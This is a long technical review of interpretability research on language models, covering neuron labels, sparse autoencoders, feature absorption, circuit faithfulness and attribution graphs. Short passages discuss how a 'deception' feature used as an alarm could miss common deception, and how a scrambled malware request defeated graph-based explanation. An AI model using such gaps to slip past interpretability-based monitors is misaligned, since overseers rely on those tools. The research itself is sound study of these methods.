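Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL labels for coverage, exclusivity and use. To give the labels a good chance, they randomly chose 300 from the roughly 1,700 that had scored 0.8 or higher, the top 0.6 percent.

To measure coverage, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them in sentences. On average, the neuron was active on 64 percent of them. To measure exclusivity, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label, and 50 percent did. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Combining the two measures gives an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels are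 therefore informative, but among these 300 neurons, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

Testing whether a model uses a neuron as its label describes requires an intervention. If a neuron stands for the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". Huang and colleagues ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. They picked neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had given them the relevant label, and swapped a growing share of each layer. On most tasks this worked no better than picking neurons at random, though it worked somewhat better for numbers.

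Picking neurons by how closely their measured activations followed the concept worked far better than picking them by label. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that followed it most closely accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So some neurons did carry the concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer as intended. That failure is weaker evidence against any single label, since a neuron can contribute to a concept that hundreds of others also carry.

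Some labels are too vague to test. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings or all Italian food.

### Labels on random networks

If good labels show what a network has learned, a network with random weights should not get them, because it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

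In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored somewhat lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token got a different vector each time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector every time, and multiplying by random weights preserves much of that regularity. An autoencoder can therefore find features that are each active on a single word, which makes them easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but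 not in the random models.

Even single-word features could receive labels that were more abstract than the evidence supported. In one random network, the three strongest examples for a feature contained "Starkville", a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, but the feature was labeled as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something."

An average label score can't show that a network has learned abstract concepts unless a random copy of the network scores much lower. But a feature can detect "Stark" even in a random network, and Heap and colleagues don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless.

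### Dictionary size

A list of labelled features looks like an inventory of a network's concepts, so it matters whether a different autoencoder would give a different list. The researcher chooses the number of features, called the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B.

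"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some additions reduced the error in reconstructing the network's activations, because the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. Others increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already had similar features and now counted the same information twice. These features had to replace their counterparts instead. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and the lack of a label for a concept doesn't show that the concept is absent from the network.

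Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Many of their features are narrower versions of a broad feature, but some combine several features, as in the blue square example. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two for each coloured shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time.

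To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one. The second autoencoder broke a feature labelled "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that "Einstein" need not be a basic unit, but not that the network builds it from those parts, which also depend on the second autoencoder's sparsity penalty and dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. A claim about how many concepts a network has, or which ones are basic, would need to hold across sizes.

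### Feature absorption

A feature can have a clear label and still fail to activate on obvious examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always clear. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the model could spell correctly. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

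The "short" feature supplied first-letter information in place of the main feature. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that overlapped with "starts with S", ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The label "short" correctly described when the feature was active but omitted the first-letter information it added.

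The training loss explains this. In a toy version, Chanin and colleagues used one property that is present in 25 percent of inputs and another that is present in 5 percent, always together with the first. With the names from the real case:

| | One feature per property | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on other words beginning with S (20% of inputs) | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" (5% of inputs) | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" only |
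| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reproduce the activations perfectly, because the "short" feature's direction in the second includes the direction for S. Absorption activates fewer features, so training tends to produce it. Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the loss whenever one property implies another in this way, and they found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

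Changing the sparsity helps only partly. In autoencoders with few active features, first-letter features tended to miss many words that start with their letter but rarely activated on other words. With many active features, they tended to miss fewer words but activate more often on the wrong ones. None of the autoencoders matched a linear probe. *Tree SAE* (2026), which trains autoencoders to learn hierarchies of features, still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption.

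This matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. A feature labelled "deception" might be inactive on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own features. Checking the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal this, because the feature is active in all of them.

### Replacing units with their labels

If a label captures when a unit is active, a program given only the label and the text should be able to replace the unit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They first replaced the layer's MLP block with a transcoder, in which 32 of the 32,768 features were active at a time. They then gave Llama 3 8B each feature's label and the text so far, and had it predict how active the feature should be on the last token. The transcoder's decoder turned these predictions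 into an output for the rest of the model. For 10,000 texts, this took about 327 million predictions.

The result was about as bad as replacing the transcoder's output with zeros. The model predicted text only as well as a version of Pythia that had seen 10 to 15 percent of its training data. Some of this loss came from the transcoder itself, because even with its real activations the model did only as well as a version that had seen 25 percent of the data. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

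The main reason was that a label often seemed to fit the text when its feature was inactive. Even if the labels correctly ruled out 99 percent of inactive features, there would still be about 327 false alarms per token, ten times the number of active features. The labels ruled out only about 80 percent, which would mean about 6,500 false alarms. Paulo and Belrose therefore rescaled each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly the feature is active. This removed many false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

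This is a much harder test than a correlation on ten passages, because the predictions must be right for all the features at once. The small language model that made the predictions, or the use of single-sentence labels, may explain part of the failure. Labels with higher detection scores did predict activity better, so the ordinary scores have some value. Even a success would have left the claim of use partly untested, because the decoder already contains each feature's effect on the network and the label has to predict only the feature's activity.

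### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders are popular in large part because people believe neurons are too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief comes from misreading early evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly.

The best-known evidence that one neuron can represent unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape shared by both. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent were interpretable after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range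 of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas under superposition we would expect neurons that combine unrelated concepts.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. By contrast, in OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which Cammarata started, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

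Whether a neuron has one job depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth from one meaning to a neighbouring one recursive generalization. Someone who has followed the neuron's training can understand it, but a reader who saw only the label "do it yourself" would wrongly assume that it responds to nothing else. Weak activations also make it hard to decide what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages shift with the threshold for counting such cases.

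A second Goodfire post suggests that weak activations may matter little to the network. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent in models that send each token through a few of many available MLP blocks. If so, labels based on strong activations leave out less than the recipe example might suggest. But an average over ordinary text can hide large effects on a few unusual inputs. testingthewaters also objects that the findings depend on which texts Goodfire used, and the BERT results are a good reason to take this objection seriously. testingthewaters calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

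Other researchers doubted how much the argument changes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the post gives the public too optimistic a view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Potts doesn't champion the alternative either. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on his Stanford website, mentions that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and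 for detecting concepts.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that the work is not a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Two checks from the older experiments would be useful in the audit. The first is to include random directions without telling the judges, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The second is to replace Qwen's neurons with simulators that predict activations from the labels alone. If the model still worked, the labels would pass a test that the 2025 labels failed.

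## Circuit diagrams

A circuit diagram shows how several units of a network work together on a task, whereas a feature label describes a single unit. The circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers believe performs the task. They draw the parts as boxes, often labeled with a function, and the connections as arrows. Readers tend to conclude that each part has only the labeled function, that nothing left out of the diagram matters, and that no other diagram would fit.

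### Finding a circuit

Researchers begin with a task that has a clear right answer and write a contrasting version of each prompt. The most-studied task is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The contrasting prompt has the same grammar but three different names, so no name is the obvious answer. The circuit therefore usually leaves out steps that both prompts share, such as working out that a name should come next.

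The researchers then treat the network as a graph. Each attention head and MLP block is a node, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. They can score each edge by patching it from the contrasting prompt and measuring how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,581 edges in a model with only 410 million parameters.

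Gradients give a cheaper estimate. If an edge carries a on the original prompt and a′ on the contrasting one, and m measures performance on the task, the estimated effect of patching the edge is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

This scores all the edges together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, much as Integrated Gradients does.

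Pruning removes the edges that seem not to matter. ACDC, an automated method, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Other methods keep the top-scoring edges or train a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving performance. Finally, researchers run the remaining circuit with everything outside it ablated.

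### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand how GPT-2 small does this task. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Role in the example |
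|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry that signal to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
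| Backup name movers | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles separately. For each of the three name movers, they calculated the head's output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They acknowledge testing the duplicate token heads and induction heads less thoroughly.

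The diagram leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues kept intact throughout. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these later blocks together made the model unable to do the task. The model therefore needs more than the 26 heads in the diagram.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's. Let F(M) be the average lead in the whole model M, and F(C) the average lead when only the heads in circuit C work normally and the others have average values. The circuit should meet three criteria:

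- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit. Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model should leave them with similar leads.
- Minimality: for every part v, there is some set K such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each part should matter at least once certain others are gone.

Completeness matters because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough. A diagram of one route is perfectly faithful, but removing that route leaves nothing in the diagram, while the network still gives the right answer by the other route. A test for minimality has to allow for removing other parts first, because in a diagram of both routes, removing a part of one has no effect while the other still works.

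GPT-2 small had an average lead of 3.56, and the circuit's lead differed by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 percent of the model's lead. Ablating all the name movers lowered the lead by only 5 percent because of self-repair, which is how Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups from both the circuit and the model, the two leads stayed close. But by searching deliberately, they found sets whose removal separated the leads by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original lead. The circuit was therefore faithful but not complete. As for minimality, every part of the circuit changed the lead by at least 1 percent of its original value in some setting, which is a low bar.

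A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the model's lead, within 0.1, but it did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would therefore choose the diagram that leaves out more of the mechanism.

The best evidence for the circuit is a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without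 the circuit.

### What the 87 percent depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The original score came from replacing whole heads' outputs with averages at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead, which tests the arrows more directly, gave a median score well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using values from individual contrasting prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

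A circuit's score, which is its lead as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Dividing the average leads gives 3.3/4.1, or 80 percent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 300, gives 188 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a good average is partly the result of prompts where the circuit's lead is too large offsetting prompts where it is too small.

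There is often no correct choice of ablation, because the ablation helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are x. One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Setting that edge to zero breaks the program, but patching it from another prompt has no effect because the positions are the same, so the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. When Miller and colleagues matched the expected circuit to the ablation, three automated methods recovered it perfectly.

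### Six circuits under formal tests

A faithfulness score doesn't show how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
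- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the experimenter added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits deliberately built into networks and four that researchers had discovered. Among the discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python comment, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

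| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because the tests only detect differences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

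A circuit that fails these tests can still pick out important parts of the network. The indirect object and greater-than circuits contain unnecessary edges and leave out some of the task's information, but they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges.

### Different circuits for the same task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a second indirect object circuit in GPT-2 by training a mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the other name on every test prompt. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had 11 edges in common. Twenty found without it, from different random starts, still shared only 20 edges.

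Part of this variety arises because the target is easy to meet, as a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues also tried a different pruning method with two targets. When the circuits had to get the task right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent, so the stricter target narrowed the choice but still allowed more than one circuit.

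Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits are not backups, because all of them are present and active in normal operation. But their results make it hard to see the circuits as separate working routes. Removing either of the first two circuits reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 percent, roughly chance, even though almost all of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 edges they share are essential to both, or a circuit that works alone may work differently when the rest of the network is running.

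A three-edge circuit from the same work shows how that could happen. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head and then to the output, and it gets 86.7 percent of prompts right. The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right answer. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to every token. It lowers the logit of each name it attends to, so "John", which appears twice, loses more than "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, whereas in the intact model the same head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit.

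### Seventy-five circuits for copying

When two circuits differ, researchers often infer that the network uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers ran ACDC three times per model on each of five sets of tokens, four grouped from rare to common and one mixed, which produced 75 circuits.

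The circuits differed somewhat more between groups than within them, which suggested specialisation. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by the circuits of all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. Specialised edges should mainly help on their own kind of token, but the average improvement on the other kinds was 81 to 97 percent as large. In the largest model, for example, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own tokens and 0.733 on the others.

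Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99 percent or more of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. But edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 percent across the models, with the lowest percentage in the largest model.

Repeating the search on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts. A single diagram may therefore include many edges that another run would have pruned.

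How researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any part that has at least one edge in the circuit, while edge-level scoring keeps only the edges the method selected. For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level scoring than under edge-level scoring, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest (about 0.97 versus 0.12). Researchers can therefore credit the few edges in a diagram with accuracy that depends on hundreds of edges it leaves out.

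Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for rare and common tokens carry out the same computation. Swapping activations between prompts with rare and common tokens supports this, since the answer followed the swapped activation at least 94 percent of the time in the four larger models. Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, those for rarer tokens were 92.1 percent accurate on common tokens, while those for common tokens were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones, probably because the circuits for rarer tokens are larger and include more of the shared edges. The study covers one copying task in one family of models. It also has no case where the same task is known to use two mechanisms, which it would need to show that its tests can detect a real difference.

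### Several mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite mistake is to draw one circuit for a task that the network does in several ways. Discovery methods usually average each edge's score over all prompts, so they return a single circuit even for such a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, addition and recalling which object was in which box. In the table, 1 means that a circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything.

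| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as the specialised ones, and 98 percent of its edges came from at least one of them. A reader could not tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within each of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The 7 pairs with no transfer are the best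 evidence of separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer may mean only that one version requires everything the other does and more.

Transfer is a better test than comparing edges, because the median edge overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, not far below the 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores and then finding one circuit per group. The grouping separated unrelated tasks completely. For the 7 pairs, the groups largely matched the two versions, but the resulting circuits clearly covered different versions in only 4 pairs, compared with 2 for random groups. On the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance, so the groups are hypotheses that still need testing.

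A circuit may also be barely specific to its task. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models and ablated each one. With circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points with a second scoring method. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but typically only about 4 percent of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. The two scoring methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

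### Readable circuits that are wrong

Circuits might be more trustworthy in networks trained to be simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

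One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block produces one signal that marks the opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions with patching, and removing the circuits severely impaired the model.

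Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. That design should fail on long lists, where extra tokens dilute the average. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

A 2026 replication on models trained on simple stories also produced small, readable circuits, but some of them misrepresented the model. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Peter fell, Rita helped" with the pronoun for the person named first. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. This shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning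 runs that reached the target performance produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender prompts.

Other circuits worked differently from the full model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned version, which still produced the answer only because its remaining parts responded to almost nothing but names. Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, though this circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

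The replication shows that a circuit can be small, accurate and easy to read without being what the network uses. It doesn't show that the quotation mark or bracket circuits are wrong, because it replaced ablated parts with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages.

### What "the circuit" can mean

Researchers can reply that "the circuit" is just a name for what their method found. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse set of parts and connections that recovers much of a task's performance and depends on the method used to find it. Wang and colleagues use the indefinite article in their subtitle, "a Circuit", and they published the search that exposed the circuit's gaps. Chen and colleagues consider discovered circuits meaningful as long as nobody takes one to be the only mechanism.

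This is a good defence of a claim like "these 26 heads reproduce 87 percent of the lead when the others have average values". It doesn't justify using the diagram to decide which part to remove from a model, or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts. Those uses are justified only if the intact network uses the parts in the roles the diagram gives them.

A study that publishes a circuit should state which ablation method and contrasting prompts it used, test the diagram's arrows by ablating the corresponding edges, and report how much scores vary across prompts. Repeating the search from several random starts shows which edges are stable, and testing each circuit on other versions of the task shows how widely it applies. Ablating another task's circuit and pruning for a nonsense task are controls that show how much of the result would have appeared with any circuit.

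An experimenter can test whether the rest of the network is unimportant by ablating different subsets of it, chosen at random or to do as much damage as possible. Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is a weaker test, because pruning can select a combination of deletions whose harmful effects cancel out. Comparing each part's activations before and after pruning can reveal parts that have changed roles, like the head that stopped attending to names.

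The diagram should also predict some of the full network's behavior on prompts that were not used to find the circuit. The extra sentence about Mary and the long lists of brackets tested this, and in both cases the full model made the mistakes the diagram predicted.

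## Attribution graphs built from replacement models

An attribution graph describes a version of the network in which researchers have replaced some parts with substitutes that are easier to interpret. It shows how the substitutes affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers find most circuits by pruning the original network instead, so each box in those diagrams stands for a real attention head, MLP block or neuron. An attribution graph shows the original network's steps only if the substitutes work in the same way as the parts they replace, though readers tend to take it as a record of those steps.

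### From transcoder to graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the best-known version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to replace the MLP blocks with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but the effect of one of its features on a later one still has to pass through the non-linear function of an MLP block. A transcoder avoids this by doing the block's own job. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

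a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ the feature values, and ŷ^ℓ the predicted output of that layer's MLP block. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the error in ŷ plus a penalty for active features. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active per token, and the normalised error was about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 percent.

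For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

That match is too poor for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model keeps the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed and adds the differences back as constants, called error nodes. Its activations and outputs on that prompt are then identical to the original's.

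Once these quantities are frozen, each active feature has a linear effect on the input to later features. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the value of s. The weight w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

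Suppose a "say Austin" feature with a threshold of 3.5 receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error node. The total exceeds the threshold, so the feature is active with a value of 6. Removing "capital" leaves 4, and the feature stays active. Removing "Texas" leaves 3, which switches the feature off, even though the edge from "Texas" supplies only half of the input.

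Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning ranks features and error nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, and by default keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80 percent of that influence. This leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, because none of the automated grouping methods they tried worked well enough. They published simplified diagrams of the parts they considered most noteworthy and deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain.

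### Error nodes

The local replacement model would match the original exactly even if the transcoder's features were never active, because the error nodes would supply every MLP output. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder has learned anything, and the transcoder should be judged by how much of the answer depends on the error nodes.

An error node has no incoming edges, so an explanation stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a misspelled and erratically capitalized request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers would particularly want to explain a model's response to such prompts, but transcoders are likely to do badly on them because they are so unlike ordinary text.

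Error nodes can also matter in ordinary sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier graphs of subject-verb agreement that used sparse autoencoders in a small Pythia model. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for example graphs of the 18-layer model, using 10 million features of each kind:

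| Measure | Prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably in part because their paths differ in length. If features account for 80 percent of the input at every step, they account for 64 percent of a two-step path and 41 percent of a four-step path. A transcoder can therefore get a better replacement score by shortening the paths, even if it doesn't account for more of the input at any step.

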